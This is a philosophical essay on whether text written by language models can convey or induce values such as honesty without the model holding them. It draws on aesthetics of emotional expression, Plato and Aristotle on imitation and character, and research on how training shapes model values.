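# Whether AI-generated text can convey or induce values without the system holding them

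## The question and the words it turns on

Language models are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then usually train further to behave as assistants. People now read stories, essays and advice written by these programs, and much of this writing favours, for example, honesty over cheating or patience over temper. When a person writes this way, readers tend to suppose that the writer cares about honesty or patience. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether a language model cares about anything. If it does not, can its text still convey a value to a reader, or change what the reader cares about? Relevant work includes moral philosophy, experiments with readers, and the philosophy of art, where people have long asked how music can be sad when nobody feels sad.

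### One story, three authors

In a hypothetical story of about a page, a customer overpays for a lamp by twenty pounds and leaves. The shopkeeper finds the extra note at closing time, works out whose it must be, and walks across town in the rain to return it. The narrator describes the walk fondly and never hints that keeping the money was a serious option.

Exactly the same text could have come from any of three authors. The first is a novelist who values honesty. The second is a cynic who thinks people who return money are fools, but who is paid by the page and knows what the magazine buys. The third is a language model whose user asked for a short story about an honest shopkeeper.

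The supposition is less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), readers trained in the humanities did not reliably distinguish the machine's poems when judging them without knowing their origin. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write a counterpart to each from a short premise. Readers generally enjoyed the model's stories more.

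### Having a value and fitting one

Tappolet and Rossi (2015) note in *What is value?* that in common speech "values" can mean the things people deem good, such as knowledge or justice, or the ideals people hold. The dispute about language models concerns the second sense. A value in this sense is something a person or system cares about and judges and chooses by, over time and across situations. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, similarly defines valuing as an attitude that grounds stable dispositions to be moved, to feel and to deliberate in certain ways. Returning a banknote once, on a whim, does not amount to valuing honesty. A person values honesty if the thought of keeping the money would make them ashamed and if honesty still matters to them when they fill in a tax return.

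Philosophers disagree about which of these ingredients matter most. Some identify valuing with a kind of desire, others with judging a thing to be good. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Zhang finds it more plausible that valuing requires judgement, motivation and emotion together. Zhang's example of judgement alone is a music lover who learns in a college class that death metal is good of its kind, goes to several concerts, and decides the headaches are not worth it. The cynic could likewise agree that honesty is good without caring about it at all.

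To hold a value is to have it as one's own, not just to produce words that fit it. Kant drew a similar distinction for conduct. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* recounts his example of a shopkeeper who, out of self-interest, does not overcharge an inexperienced customer. The price accords with duty, but duty is not the motive. Similarly, the cynic's sentences fit honesty, though the cynic does not hold it as a value.

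It is harder to say what makes a value one's own. Several philosophers whom Zhang discusses conclude that a value is not a person's own if the way they acquired it stops them from examining it or how they came by it. If these philosophers are right, a language model could have steady dispositions, pass every test of consistency, and still not have values of its own, because its developers chose the training that produced those dispositions.

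### Showing, seeming, and affecting a reader

To express a state is to show a state that one actually has. Something is expressive of a state when it looks or sounds like that state, whether or not anyone has it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* traces the distinction to work of the 1970s and 1980s and illustrates it with a Saint Bernard, whose drooping face is expressive of sadness even when the dog is happy. An actor can likewise show grief on stage without feeling it. Davies (2021), in *Artistic expression*, puts masks and willow trees in the same class. These examples concern emotions. Values have no facial expression, but a story can be expressive of them through the acts its narrator describes warmly and the choices the narrator treats as needing no explanation.

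All three versions of the shopkeeper story are expressive of a regard for honesty, since they consist of the same words. The novelist's version can also express that regard. The cynic's cannot, because the cynic has none to show, and whether the model's can depends on what the model holds. Expressing can also occur without expressiveness. If the novelist ticks "very important" next to "honesty" on a questionnaire, the tick shows a real value and has no more of its look than any other tick on the page. (Theories of expression differ on how a work comes to be expressive, and on whether somebody must stand behind it.)

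To convey a value is to make it recognisable to readers as one the text favours. By this definition, the cynic's story conveys honesty to anyone who can follow it, although the cynic does not hold that value. The novelist might hold it but fail to convey it, because the writing is so dry that readers take the story for a satire on a pedant. A passage can also be expressive of a regard for honesty in a text that does not favour honesty. For example, a swindler might give a fine speech about plain dealing in a story whose narrator admires his tricks. Readers would recognise the regard for honesty in the speech but see that the story favours the swindler.

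The remaining terms describe what happens to the reader. A text evokes a feeling when it causes the reader to have it, whatever the text itself shows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lonely party guest who recognises that a song is cheerful but stays miserable, or even finds its cheerfulness irritating. Similarly, a reader can see that the shopkeeper story favours honesty and feel nothing. Another reader, whose parents kept a shop, may feel homesick from the first line, which has nothing to do with honesty.

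Text induces a value when it causes a reader to hold that value, or to hold it more strongly. It can do this without conveying the value. For example, a story that portrays a cheat as admirable may disgust a reader and make them care more about honesty.

The opposite case, a value conveyed and not induced, has some experimental support. In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) left five- and six-year-olds alone with a toy and told them not to look at it. The experimenter then returned, told each child one of three stories, checked that the child had understood it, and asked whether the child had peeked. Each group included 36 children who had. After a story about a boy whose uncle praises him for admitting that he picked flowers, 36.1 percent of them confessed, compared with 8.3 percent after a story unrelated to honesty. After a story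 about a boy whose father punishes him for lying, only 13.9 percent confessed, which is not significantly different from the result for the unrelated story, even though the children had understood why the father punished the boy.

These numbers are weak evidence. A study with groups of 36 can easily miss a modest effect, and a child may come to care more about honesty and still be too frightened to confess. Even the successful story changed only one answer, given a few minutes later, which does not show that the children acquired a lasting value. Sai and colleagues also review earlier experiments with mixed results, including one in Romania where neither sort of story helped. *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports a larger effect in children aged seven to eleven. After the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree,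 79.2 percent behaved honestly, compared with 42.6 percent after the tortoise and the hare. But the experimenter also asked the children who heard the Washington story to tell the truth like Washington, so the figure combines the effects of the story and the request.

### How a model comes to write the story

Like the novelist and the cynic, the model has a history that explains its sentences. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages of training in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, the model processes a corpus of text and code, often trillions of words long. At each point it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It learns, for example, to give "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In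 post-training, developers train it further on selected examples of requests and good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours replies that are helpful, honest and harmless.

Values can enter at the first stage without anyone intending it. Authors typically write arguments and actions that their readers will find morally acceptable, so the patterns a model learns from their texts implicitly include ethical values, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). If shopkeepers who are overpaid return the money in most stories, a model continuing such a story will probably have the shopkeeper return it too. However, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that a corpus includes the positions that authors and their characters perform on the page, which need not be the authors' own. The cynic's magazine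 stories therefore teach a model the same lesson as the novelist's.

Post-training adds written standards. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, states in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to have good values in the way a person can, and to be "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses such principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. Anthropic concedes that the outputs might not always live up to the document. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

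Post-training starts from a model that already has value leanings, and developers do not fully control what it adds. Part of post-training often relies on a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of a human judge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the value leanings of ten reward models differed according to the base model each was built from. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three base models on eleven sets of survey answers. The share of answers giving one social group's majority opinion ranged across the sets from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly favoured the better-represented group's opinion more strongly than the training answers did, while models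 that reasoned first stayed close to the proportions in those answers. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

The last item is the user's request. The user asked for an honest shopkeeper, but could have asked for one who keeps the note without guilt. Developers limit the effect of such instructions. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI describes a "Chain of Command", a scheme for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

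Three groups of people may therefore leave their values in the text:

- the authors of the human writing in the corpus;
- the developers, together with the raters they employ and the companies that build products on the model;
- the users who ask for the text.

### The argument

The reasoning that would deny any value to the model's story is short.

1. Only what holds a value can convey it.
2. Language models hold no values.
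3. So the text of language models conveys no values.

Klinge and colleagues make a similar argument. They claim that language models have no inner lives or artistic intentions, so they produce kitsch, meaning competent and likeable work that looks like art but has nothing to communicate. Their argument concerns artistic value rather than values such as honesty or patience, but it also infers that the work is empty because its producer is.

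The cynic's story counts against premise one, because it conveys honesty as a value although the cynic does not hold that value. A defender can reply that the cynic cares about other things, knows what caring is like, and so can convincingly pretend to care about honesty. Premise one then becomes the claim that only something with values of some kind can convey any value. This weaker premise is more plausible and, with premise two, yields the same conclusion, so the cynic alone does not refute the argument.

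The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They show only that the model conveys nothing. For its text to convey nothing, it must also be true that nobody else conveys a value through it. A printing press holds no values, but printed sermons convey the preacher's. The authors, developers and users behind a model's story might likewise convey values through it. However, the preacher chose the words of the sermon, while nobody in those three groups chose the words of the shopkeeper story. Whether AI-generated text can convey values depends in large part on how much that difference matters.

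Premise two is also contested. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) grants that model output appears to have direction and structure but denies that it has a human creator's intrinsic intentionality, meaning mental states directed by the creator's own purposes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models have a stable "value core", but also that their answers vary when researchers repeat a question. A general description of how models are trained cannot settle the matter. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system trained to predict the next word can do nothing except predict words.

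Even if both premises are true and the gap can be closed, the argument applies only to conveying values, not to inducing them. To induce a value is to cause someone to hold it, and a cause need not hold, show or favour any value. A serious illness can lead someone to value time with their children, and a sunset may do something similar, though whether a story affects people as a sunset does is a separate dispute. A reader of the model's story might count their change more carefully the next day and go back to a shop to return a stranger's five pounds. The two premises don't rule that out, so the argument gives no reason to stop worrying about how machine-written text affects its readers, or to stop hoping that it will do them good.

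## Expressing a feeling or value, and sounding as if one has it

The claim that only something with a value can convey it resembles an older claim about art, that a work can be sad only if somebody put their own sadness into it. Philosophers have argued about the older claim for more than a century. They mostly discuss emotions, and their usual test case is music without words, which has no characters who could feel the sadness.

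The same puzzle arises when a woman whose dog has died asks a language model for a poem of mourning, and it writes twelve lines that she and other dog owners find very sad. Suppose the model feels nothing. Is the poem still sad, and does it express anyone's grief?

### Theories that need a maker who feels

Leo Tolstoy (1897), in *What is Art?*, held that art conveys feelings much as speech conveys thoughts. In his example, a boy who has met a wolf describes the wood, how carefree he had felt, the wolf's movements and how close it came. If he feels the fear again as he tells the story, and his listeners come to feel it too, he has made art. A boy who had often been afraid of wolves could also make art by inventing such a meeting, provided that he draws on the fear he felt. Making other people yawn by yawning isn't art, because an artist passes the feeling on deliberately, through words or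 other outward signs.

Tolstoy thought that art infects people more strongly when the feeling is individual, when the artist transmits it clearly and, above all, when the artist is sincere. He also predicted that people resist a work once they sense that its author does not feel what it is meant to express, and that even the cleverest technique then repels them.

By Tolstoy's definition, a model without feelings cannot make art, even if its poem makes many readers cry. He separately predicts that an audience will be put off if it senses that the author doesn't feel what the work expresses, but that impression can be wrong. If the machine's poems in *Creating a digital poet* lacked feeling, readers who didn't know the poems' origin could not reliably detect the lack.

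Collins explains in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression* that, for Tolstoy, the feeling exists first and the artist then puts it into outward form. In *The Principles of Art*, Collingwood (1938) argued instead that the feeling takes shape as the artist works with words or paint. At first, a person is aware only that something is stirring in them. They find out what it is by expressing it, and a sense of oppression lifts, though the emotion stays. Someone who puts anger into bitter words is still angry afterwards, but now recognises the feeling as anger, and as this particular anger.

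Collingwood distinguishes expressing an emotion from describing, arousing or betraying it. Saying "I am angry" only describes an emotion by putting it in a general class, and a poet who calls something "dreadful" likewise labels the terror instead of expressing it. Someone who sets out to frighten an audience acts like a doctor treating a patient, choosing a stimulus that works on people of that sort, and need not be frightened. Someone who turns pale and stammers betrays fear without becoming any clearer about it. Collingwood is therefore unimpressed by an actress who can weep real tears. He wants her to make clear, to herself and the audience, what the tears are about.

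Collingwood says that a would-be artist must already have unexpressed emotions, so a model without emotions cannot express or betray any. It can arouse emotions, which Collingwood counts as a craft. The dog poem fits his description of craft closely because the woman's request fixed the kind of emotion before the writing began, and Collingwood denies that an artist proper can set out to write an elegy. That condition is very strict. It would also disqualify a human composer who accepts a commission for a requiem, so it can't separate machines from people.

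Collingwood's account of readers is more problematic. He thinks that a reader who understands a poem expresses an emotion of their own in the poet's words, and that this is how we know the poet was expressing one. Suppose the woman reads the model's lines and sees for the first time that her grief is partly guilt about the last visit to the vet. She has become clear about her feeling, which is what Collingwood means by expressing it. Either the model expressed an emotion too or, as is much easier to believe, a reader's success is poor evidence that the writer expressed one.

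Collingwood might refuse to call the model's lines a poem. In a footnote he mocks the idea that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the works of Shakespeare by accident, saying that people who believe this confuse the works with a series of printed letters. But he illustrates the confusion with an archaeologist who digs up the text and cannot read English, whereas the woman can read the poem.

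### The cheerful composer

The standard objection to these theories is that composers often do not feel the way their music sounds. Davies (2006) points out in *The Expression of Emotion in Music* that composers have written sad requiems while gleeful about receiving the commission. A long composition may also take months or years to write, and its composer will feel many different emotions in that time. The philosopher James Young, quoted by Collins (2021) in *Davies and Levinson on the Musical Expression of Emotion*, says that Mozart was distressed when he wrote some of his sunniest music.

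The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* gives a further, stronger objection. A sad composer who is bad at composing may write a piece that does not sound sad. What the composer felt is therefore separate from how the piece sounds and can't explain it.

Tolstoy can answer part of this objection, because he requires the artist to call up a feeling while working, and a cheerful person can do that by remembering grief. Collingwood can answer that a composer may discover in the work a sadness he didn't know he had. But then no report of a composer's mood could count against the theory, and the theory could explain a bad composer's failure only as a failure to express.

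Jenefer Robinson, who has tried to revive the expression theory, writes that in ordinary life an expression of emotion comes from somebody who is actually experiencing the emotion and reveals it to others, and that artistic expression has the same basic structure. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Robinson defends this as a valuable use of music's expressiveness, not as an explanation of it. This more limited claim seems right, because it keeps what Wiltsher (2018), in *Feeling, Emotion, and Imagination*, finds attractive in expression theories, the wish for art that puts us in touch with someone else's viewpoint, without requiring every sad tune to have a sad composer.

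Davies also holds that composers sometimes express themselves. A sad carver can express sadness by carving a mask to match it, although the mask would look just as sad if the carver were happy. The woman could use the model's poem in a similar way. If she asks for five drafts and, at the burial, reads out the one that matches what she feels, she expresses her grief with it, though she wrote none of it.

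### Sadness without an owner

Peter Kivy explains how music can be sad without appealing to its maker's feelings. He compares it with a Saint Bernard's drooping face, which looks sad whatever the dog feels. On his account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the contour theory, a melody is expressive of sadness because it resembles a sad person's speech, or moves slowly and downwards as a sad person does. Minor chords resemble neither, so Kivy says they sound sad by convention. It is unclear how that convention could have started if the chords had sounded neutral to begin with.

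Davies holds a similar view but gives more weight to bodily movement. As Collins states it, a piece of music is expressive of an emotion if and only if its dynamic structure perceptually resembles that of behaviour characteristic of someone who feels that emotion. Davies adds that music that expresses sadness in this way is literally sad, in the secondary sense people use when they say that a man always looks miserable but is usually in a happy mood.

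Text has less of this kind of resemblance to work with. A poem read aloud has pace and pitch, and heavy lines may drag like a tired walk, but words on a page have no such movement. Naming the emotion doesn't help, since the sentence "I am sad" is about sadness but isn't expressive of it in the way a sad face is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this sentence to distinguish music from language, but the point applies equally to a chatbot that reports a low mood. Text can, however, describe a person who keeps reaching for a dog's lead that is no longer on its hook. A model can write such a description, and the description's resemblance to grieving behaviour doesn't depend on how the words were produced.

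Whether someone contrived the sadness might still matter. Davies observes that willow trees droop by accident and that their sadness calls for little response. A composer contrives the sadness of a piece, so listeners can reasonably ask whether it tells them anything about sadness. The dog poem falls somewhere between the two, because the woman asked for a sad poem and developers trained a system that could supply one, but perhaps nobody chose the line that makes readers cry.

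Jerrold Levinson objects that everything resembles everything else in some way. Even a cup of coffee resembles sadness in some respect, but nobody thinks the coffee is expressive of sadness. On Levinson's own view, as Collins defines it, a passage of music is expressive of an emotion if and only if a listener experienced in the genre readily hears it, in context, as an expression of that emotion. Since only a being with a psychology can literally express anything, hearing music this way involves imagining someone who is expressing the emotion. This persona may have no features beyond the emotion and the gesture that expresses it.

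Davies replies that many competent listeners are not aware of imagining anybody. He also doubts that music constrains the imagining enough, because losing one's temper and bursting with joy can involve very similar movement. Levinson answers the first objection by letting the persona, a close relative of the implied author whom a reader infers from a text, stay in the background. Both objections are weaker against text. Readers naturally take a first-person poem as somebody speaking, and they can learn a good deal from the words about who is speaking and why. The dog poem can therefore be expressive of grief by Levinson's standard even if the griever does not exist.

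Levinson's definition relies on the phrase "experienced in the genre", but it does not determine whether the dog poem's genre is elegy or machine output. If readers come to treat machine-written poems as a separate genre, and experienced readers of that genre stop hearing a speaker, then by his definition the same words will stop being expressive of grief.

Arousal theories instead explain music's expressiveness by its effect on listeners. In the simplest version, music is sad if it makes suitable listeners sad. Davies thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because listeners are moved by a sadness they already hear in the music. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Matravers defends a more careful version, in which sad music normally arouses the kind of feelings that would be an appropriate response to a person expressing sadness, such as pity or sadness itself.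 A review of Matravers's *Art and Emotion* in Times Higher Education describes the aroused state as non-cognitive, meaning that the listener need not have any particular thought.

The dog poem could easily pass that test. But Justine Kingsbury asks on what grounds Matravers can call it inappropriate for a listener to feel nothing when hearing a sad piece, since the music is inanimate and nobody is suffering. Her objection is harder to answer for machine-written work. A reader of a human elegy can at least pity the poet, but a reader who knows that a model wrote the poem may have only an imagined speaker to pity, or the woman who asked for it.

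McGuiggan (2011), in *An Account of a Valuable Phenomenon Found Primarily in Art, after Collingwood*, raises a different worry about arousal, which is that if a work mattered only for the emotion it produced, a drug that produced the same emotion could replace it. A model that can write a thousand equally moving poems about dogs makes this worry less hypothetical, but that is no evidence that any of the poems isn't sad.

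### Keeping "express" for real states

Mitchell Green's *Self-Expression* (2007) is about expressing in the strict sense. For Green, to express a state is to show it through behaviour that serves to convey it. Nobody can show you a bruise they do not have, and in the same way a person can express only the states that person is in. (What an insincere speaker still does in promising or asserting something is a question about speech acts.)

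Green's condition leaves open whether models have feelings. If a model feels nothing, its poem expresses no feeling of the model's. If a model does have feelings and is sad while writing, its text could express that sadness, but only if the text also shows it. The dog poem probably wouldn't, because the woman's request would have produced much the same poem whatever state the model was in.

For the dog poem, on the assumption that the model feels nothing, the theories give the following results.

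| Theory | What it requires | What the poem can do | What the poem cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoy | The maker calls up a feeling they have had and passes it on | Make readers sad | Be art, or unite readers with its maker in one feeling |
| Collingwood | The maker becomes clear about a particular emotion | Arouse sadness, and help a reader become clear about her own | Express or betray an emotion of the model's |
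| Kivy and Davies | The work resembles the behaviour of someone with the emotion | Be sad in the secondary, literal sense | Show, by its sad appearance alone, that anybody is sad |
| Levinson | Experienced readers readily take it as somebody's expression | Be expressive of an imagined speaker's grief | Make that speaker real |
| Matravers | It arouses a feeling that would suit a person's expression of the emotion | Be sad, if it moves suitable readers in that way | Supply a grieving author to pity |
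| Green | The maker has the state and shows it | Be expressive of grief | Express grief on the model's part |

### Helliwell on works made by AI

*AI and the Cluster Account of Art* (Helliwell 2024) addresses AI directly, starting from Berys Gaut's proposal that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines art. Gaut lists ten properties that count towards something's being art, including beauty, originality and being expressive of emotion. Having all ten makes a work art, and having only some can be enough. A work must have at least some of them, but no particular one is required. Gaut also requires that a work be the product of an action, though selecting a found object counts as an action.

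Helliwell uses Robinson's account of expressiveness, in which expressive qualities are those that emotion words name and that people grasp through the emotions they arouse. Robinson attributes such qualities to merry brooks and anguished old oak trees, and Helliwell asks why a work by an AI could not have them too. She cites a *Guardian* critic who found loneliness and anguish in work that the artist Gillian Wearing made with the image generator DALL-E 2. The oak tree is a better example, because Wearing is a human artist who may have intended to express those emotions.

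Gaut, however, writes of art being "concerned with" the expression of emotion, which seems to require more than looking expressive. Helliwell thinks an AI system is unlikely to have this concern, but its designers can. The makers of AIVA, for example, offer it as a composer of emotional soundtrack music. Whether a work by AIVA meets Gaut's description then depends on whether the concern must be the system's or can be its designers'. If the system has to express an emotion of its own, Helliwell says current AI cannot do it. She was writing about systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, and her judgement about their inner states does not automatically extend to later ones. The argument from the oak tree doesn't rely on that judgement.

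Exhibiting an individual point of view, another property on Gaut's list, is closer to values. Helliwell doubts that AI works can do this unless a consistent style is enough. She discusses a system that produced a series of blurred portraits in the same style, and attributes the consistency largely to the person who chose its training images. On Gaut's account, a work can be art without a point of view, so AI works that lack one may still be art. But this doesn't support the claim that a machine's text can favour honesty from a standpoint of its own.

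### From emotions to values

Honesty, unlike sadness, has no characteristic look. A shopkeeper crossing town to return a twenty-pound note looks like anyone else crossing town. To see the walk as honest, an observer has to know that the note isn't his, that he knows this, and that he could have kept it. Even then, he might be acting from fear of getting caught or to keep a good customer. What he does on other days, when nobody could find out, would help distinguish honesty from these motives.

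This is a serious problem for resemblance accounts. In *Music Matters*, Davies explains that music resembles behaviours that people can recognise as expressing an emotion without knowing the person's beliefs or what the emotion is about. Slumped shoulders are one such behaviour, but returning a banknote is not. Kemp (2020), in *The Artistic Expression of Feeling*, separates passing mental states from the dispositions that underlie them, and a value is much more like a disposition. It may appear as pride on one occasion and shame on another, which look different.

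Philosophers and critics nonetheless speak of art as expressing more than emotions. In *The expression and arousal of emotion in music*, Robinson assumes that music often expresses qualities of personality, such as nobility and aggressiveness, as well as sadness. Kemp mentions that Guy Sircello, relying on critics' writing, thought art could express "nobility of soul". Tolstoy says the feelings art can transmit include courage, self-devotion and love of one's country. These examples make the step from emotions to values look natural but do not explain it. Besides, nobility suggests an upright, unhurried way of moving and aggressiveness a loud, abrupt one, but it is hard to think of a way of moving that suggests honesty.

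The best reply builds on Davies's view of music. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that long and complex passages can be expressive of attitudes that need an object, such as hope or pride, by conveying the typical succession of feelings and behaviour. A work can therefore resemble a whole sequence, and a value shows in a sequence of choices. Text can present such a sequence far better than wordless music because it can state what people believe and what they stand to lose. In a story, the shopkeeper can know whose note it is, have an unpaid bill, and later fill in a tax form on which he could safely lie. What the narrator praises, excuses or passes over also forms a pattern. A model can therefore write text that appears to value honesty.

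This reply changes the theory. Collins notes that Davies and Levinson both want listeners to hear expressiveness directly in the music, without inferring it from other features. A reader who concludes from several episodes that the narrator values honesty has made an inference, even if practised readers make it so quickly that it feels like hearing a tone of voice. Levinson's account needs less adjustment than Davies's because it already requires the audience to imagine a person, and a person can have values. Collins also thinks it works better for hope and embarrassment, which involve more thought than simple sadness or joy.

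Arousal theories adapt less well to values, because no feeling goes with honesty and nothing else. Readers may admire the shopkeeper, but they would also admire him for courage or generosity, so their admiration cannot determine which value the story is expressive of. Collingwood's account is more promising for human writers. A novelist might discover, while writing the scene with the tax form, that she cares less about honesty than she had thought. A model could produce a sentence reporting the same discovery, but on Collingwood's view the sentence would express something only if the model had become clearer about a state it was in.

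Green's condition applies to values too, and a value is as hard to show as to have. The cynic could have written the novelist's page, so the page alone is weak evidence that the novelist values honesty. More pages help somewhat, because a pretence takes effort to keep up. They help less with a model, which can write a scrupulous narrator for one user and a cheerfully dishonest one for the next, at whatever length each user wants.

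## Imitating character and stirring emotion

Socrates, the main speaker in Plato's *Republic*, considers what an ideal city should do with a poet who can imitate anybody. He suggests that the citizens honour the poet as holy and delightful, pour myrrh over his head, crown him with wool and send him to another city. He would have them keep a plainer poet, who imitates the way a good man talks. A language model takes on whatever narrator its user asks for, so it is the sort of writer Socrates would send away.

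His reasons concern character, which here means a stable pattern of feeling, choice and judgement that people can call good or bad. He fears for the imitator's character and, later in the dialogue, for the audience's.

### Plato on the imitator and the audience

Socrates first separates imitation from narration. Early in the *Iliad*, Homer reports in his own voice that the priest Chryses came to ask for his daughter's release. Homer then speaks as though he were Chryses, and Socrates counts only this as imitation in his narrow sense. Socrates retells the scene without direct speech to show that a poet could tell the story without it.

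The city's guardians, who are its soldiers, may imitate only people who are brave, sober, pious and free. Socrates thinks imitations kept up from youth far into life become habits and second nature, in body, speech and thought. The guardians need to know about bad men and madmen, but they must not play them. Socrates also treats a speaker's willingness to imitate as a sign of his character. A good man telling a story is happy to speak as another good man. Unless he is joking, he is embarrassed to speak as someone worse than himself, partly from lack of practice and partly from distaste. A worse man will imitate anything, even thunder, pulleys and barking dogs.

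Plato offers no evidence for this beyond asking whether his listener has noticed it too. Aristotle was less worried about poets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Aesthetics* (2021), he thought that a good poet can imagine himself in any character's position. His example was Homer, whom he credited with both the *Iliad* and a comic epic about ridiculous people.

Plato's argument applies only to an imitator whom practice can change. A language model fits that description during training, when the text it learns from includes swindlers' speeches. In ordinary use its parameters stay fixed, so writing a swindler's speech for one user does not change the model for the next. The worry therefore applies much more to what developers train a model on than to any one story it writes. Whether a model has anything that should be called character is a separate question.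 Its willingness to imitate is also poor evidence of any character it has, because developers train models to do what users ask.

In Book X, Socrates turns to poetry's effect on its audience. He says people enjoy watching a hero beat his breast in grief and give the highest praise to the poet who affects them most, yet take pride in staying calm in their own troubles. Poetry, he says, "feeds and waters the passions instead of drying them up" (translation quoted in the Poetry Foundation's *Essay on Poetic Theory*). This complaint would hold even if the play showed nothing about the hero's character, because it concerns how exercising emotions strengthens them.

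### Aristotle on melodies, pictures and the aulos

Aristotle, in *Politics*, asks in Book VIII whether the children of a good city should learn music. Part of his answer is that music can improve character, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Virtue involves taking pleasure in the right things, and loving and hating rightly.
2. Children therefore need above all to learn to judge rightly, and to enjoy good characters and noble actions.
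3. Rhythms and melodies contain likenesses of anger and gentleness, of courage and temperance, and of their opposites.
4. Someone who is used to feeling pleasure or pain at a likeness is close to feeling the same about the real thing.
5. So children who learn to enjoy likenesses of good character come closer to enjoying good character itself.

Aristotle supports the fourth step with the example of a statue. Someone who enjoys looking at it purely for its shape will also enjoy looking at the person it portrays. This works only if the original also has what pleases us in the likeness, and Aristotle knew that it often doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his remark in the *Poetics* that people enjoy pictures of animals that would disgust them in life. A child might similarly enjoy a brave tune for its beat.

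Aristotle wants children to play and sing because people who have never performed rarely become good judges of performance. The children can give it up when they are older, but they should practise until they delight in noble melodies, and not merely in the part of music that even some animals enjoy. On this account, a child who has learned to prefer a steady tune to a showy one may later like seeing a man keep his temper when insulted, before being able to say why such restraint is good.

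Pictures do this much less well, in Aristotle's view. Shapes and colours are only signs of character, because they show how a body looks when the person is in some emotional state. A painter can give an angry man a frown, but the frown is not itself anything like a temper. Melodies contain the likeness in themselves, and Aristotle's evidence is that listeners change as they listen. He says that the Mixolydian mode makes people sad and grave, the Dorian produces a moderate and settled temper, and the Phrygian inspires enthusiasm, by which he means something near religious frenzy. (A mode was a set of intervals on which musicians built melodies.)

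Aristotle keeps the aulos, a reed pipe that older translations call a flute, out of the schoolroom. It excites people and does not show character, so it suits occasions meant to relieve emotion. Playing it also takes a professional's skill and stops the player from using their voice. In the myth, the goddess Athena invented the aulos and threw it away because playing it made her face ugly. Aristotle thinks it more likely that she threw it away because learning to play it does nothing for the mind.

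Aristotle then accepts a division of melodies into those of character, those of action and those that excite or inspire. He says schools should use the melodies of character, while adults listening to other people perform may hear all three kinds. The exciting melodies do some good, because people seized by religious frenzy become calm after hearing frenzied sacred music, as though a doctor had treated them, and people prone to pity or fear get similar relief. Aristotle calls this *katharsis*, or purgation, and distinguishes it from moral education. So, unlike Socrates in Book X, he can say that a work merely stirs up feeling without condemning the work.

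He infers that melodies contain likenesses of character from their effect on listeners. But the aulos affects listeners at least as strongly, so an effect alone can't distinguish a likeness from a stimulus.

### What a likeness of character is

Brüllmann (2013), in *Music Builds Character*, points out that two things can have the same effect without resembling each other. Onions and bad news, for example, both make people cry, but an onion does not resemble bad news. Plato mostly treats representation and emotional effect separately, asking what a work represents and whether it does so correctly, and then asking how it moves people. Aristotle seems to treat them as one question.

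Brüllmann's explanation is that Aristotle understood virtue differently from Plato. Plato treats fear as a force that courage must withstand, whereas Aristotle thinks that being courageous partly consists in fearing the right things to the right degree. On Aristotle's view, someone who feels too much fear and masters it has only self-control. If a balanced feeling is part of temperance, then a melody that produces this feeling gives the listener part of temperance, and enjoying the melody includes enjoying that part.

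Brüllmann concedes that Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* requires feelings at the right time, towards the right people and for the right reasons, and that people acquire virtues by repeatedly acting well. A tune supplies none of this. But Brüllmann thinks Aristotle needed to show only that music has some influence on character, which would be enough to justify music lessons.

Cagnoli Fiecconi argues in *Harmonia, Melos and Rhythmos* that the feelings music produces cannot explain its value as moral education. Music without words can make people feel combative without any thought of an insult or revenge. Practising this anger cannot teach anyone when to be angry, or with whom. A teacher could not simply choose music that arouses good emotions either, because joy, anger and fear are each right on some occasions and wrong on others.

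She looks for the likeness in order over time, since melodies and actions unfold and pictures do not. The *Problems*, a collection that probably comes from Aristotle's school, explains that melodies have character even without words because they are movements, as actions are. A good action also needs the right parts in the right order. Someone who saves a drowning child well, for example, swims fast and then gives first aid. A fine melody also has the right parts, suitably arranged, and people should enjoy it for its own sake, as they should do good actions for their own sake. Children who learn to hear such order are training an ability they can later apply to conduct.

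This explains the contrast with pictures, which Brüllmann admits his own account leaves unexplained. But the resemblance is thin, because a well-planned burglary also has the right parts in the right order. Cagnoli Fiecconi can exclude the burglary because she requires an action's goal to be worthwhile, but a wordless melody cannot show its goal. It is also an empirical question whether a trained ear makes anyone a better judge of conduct, and Aristotle never explains how the training works.

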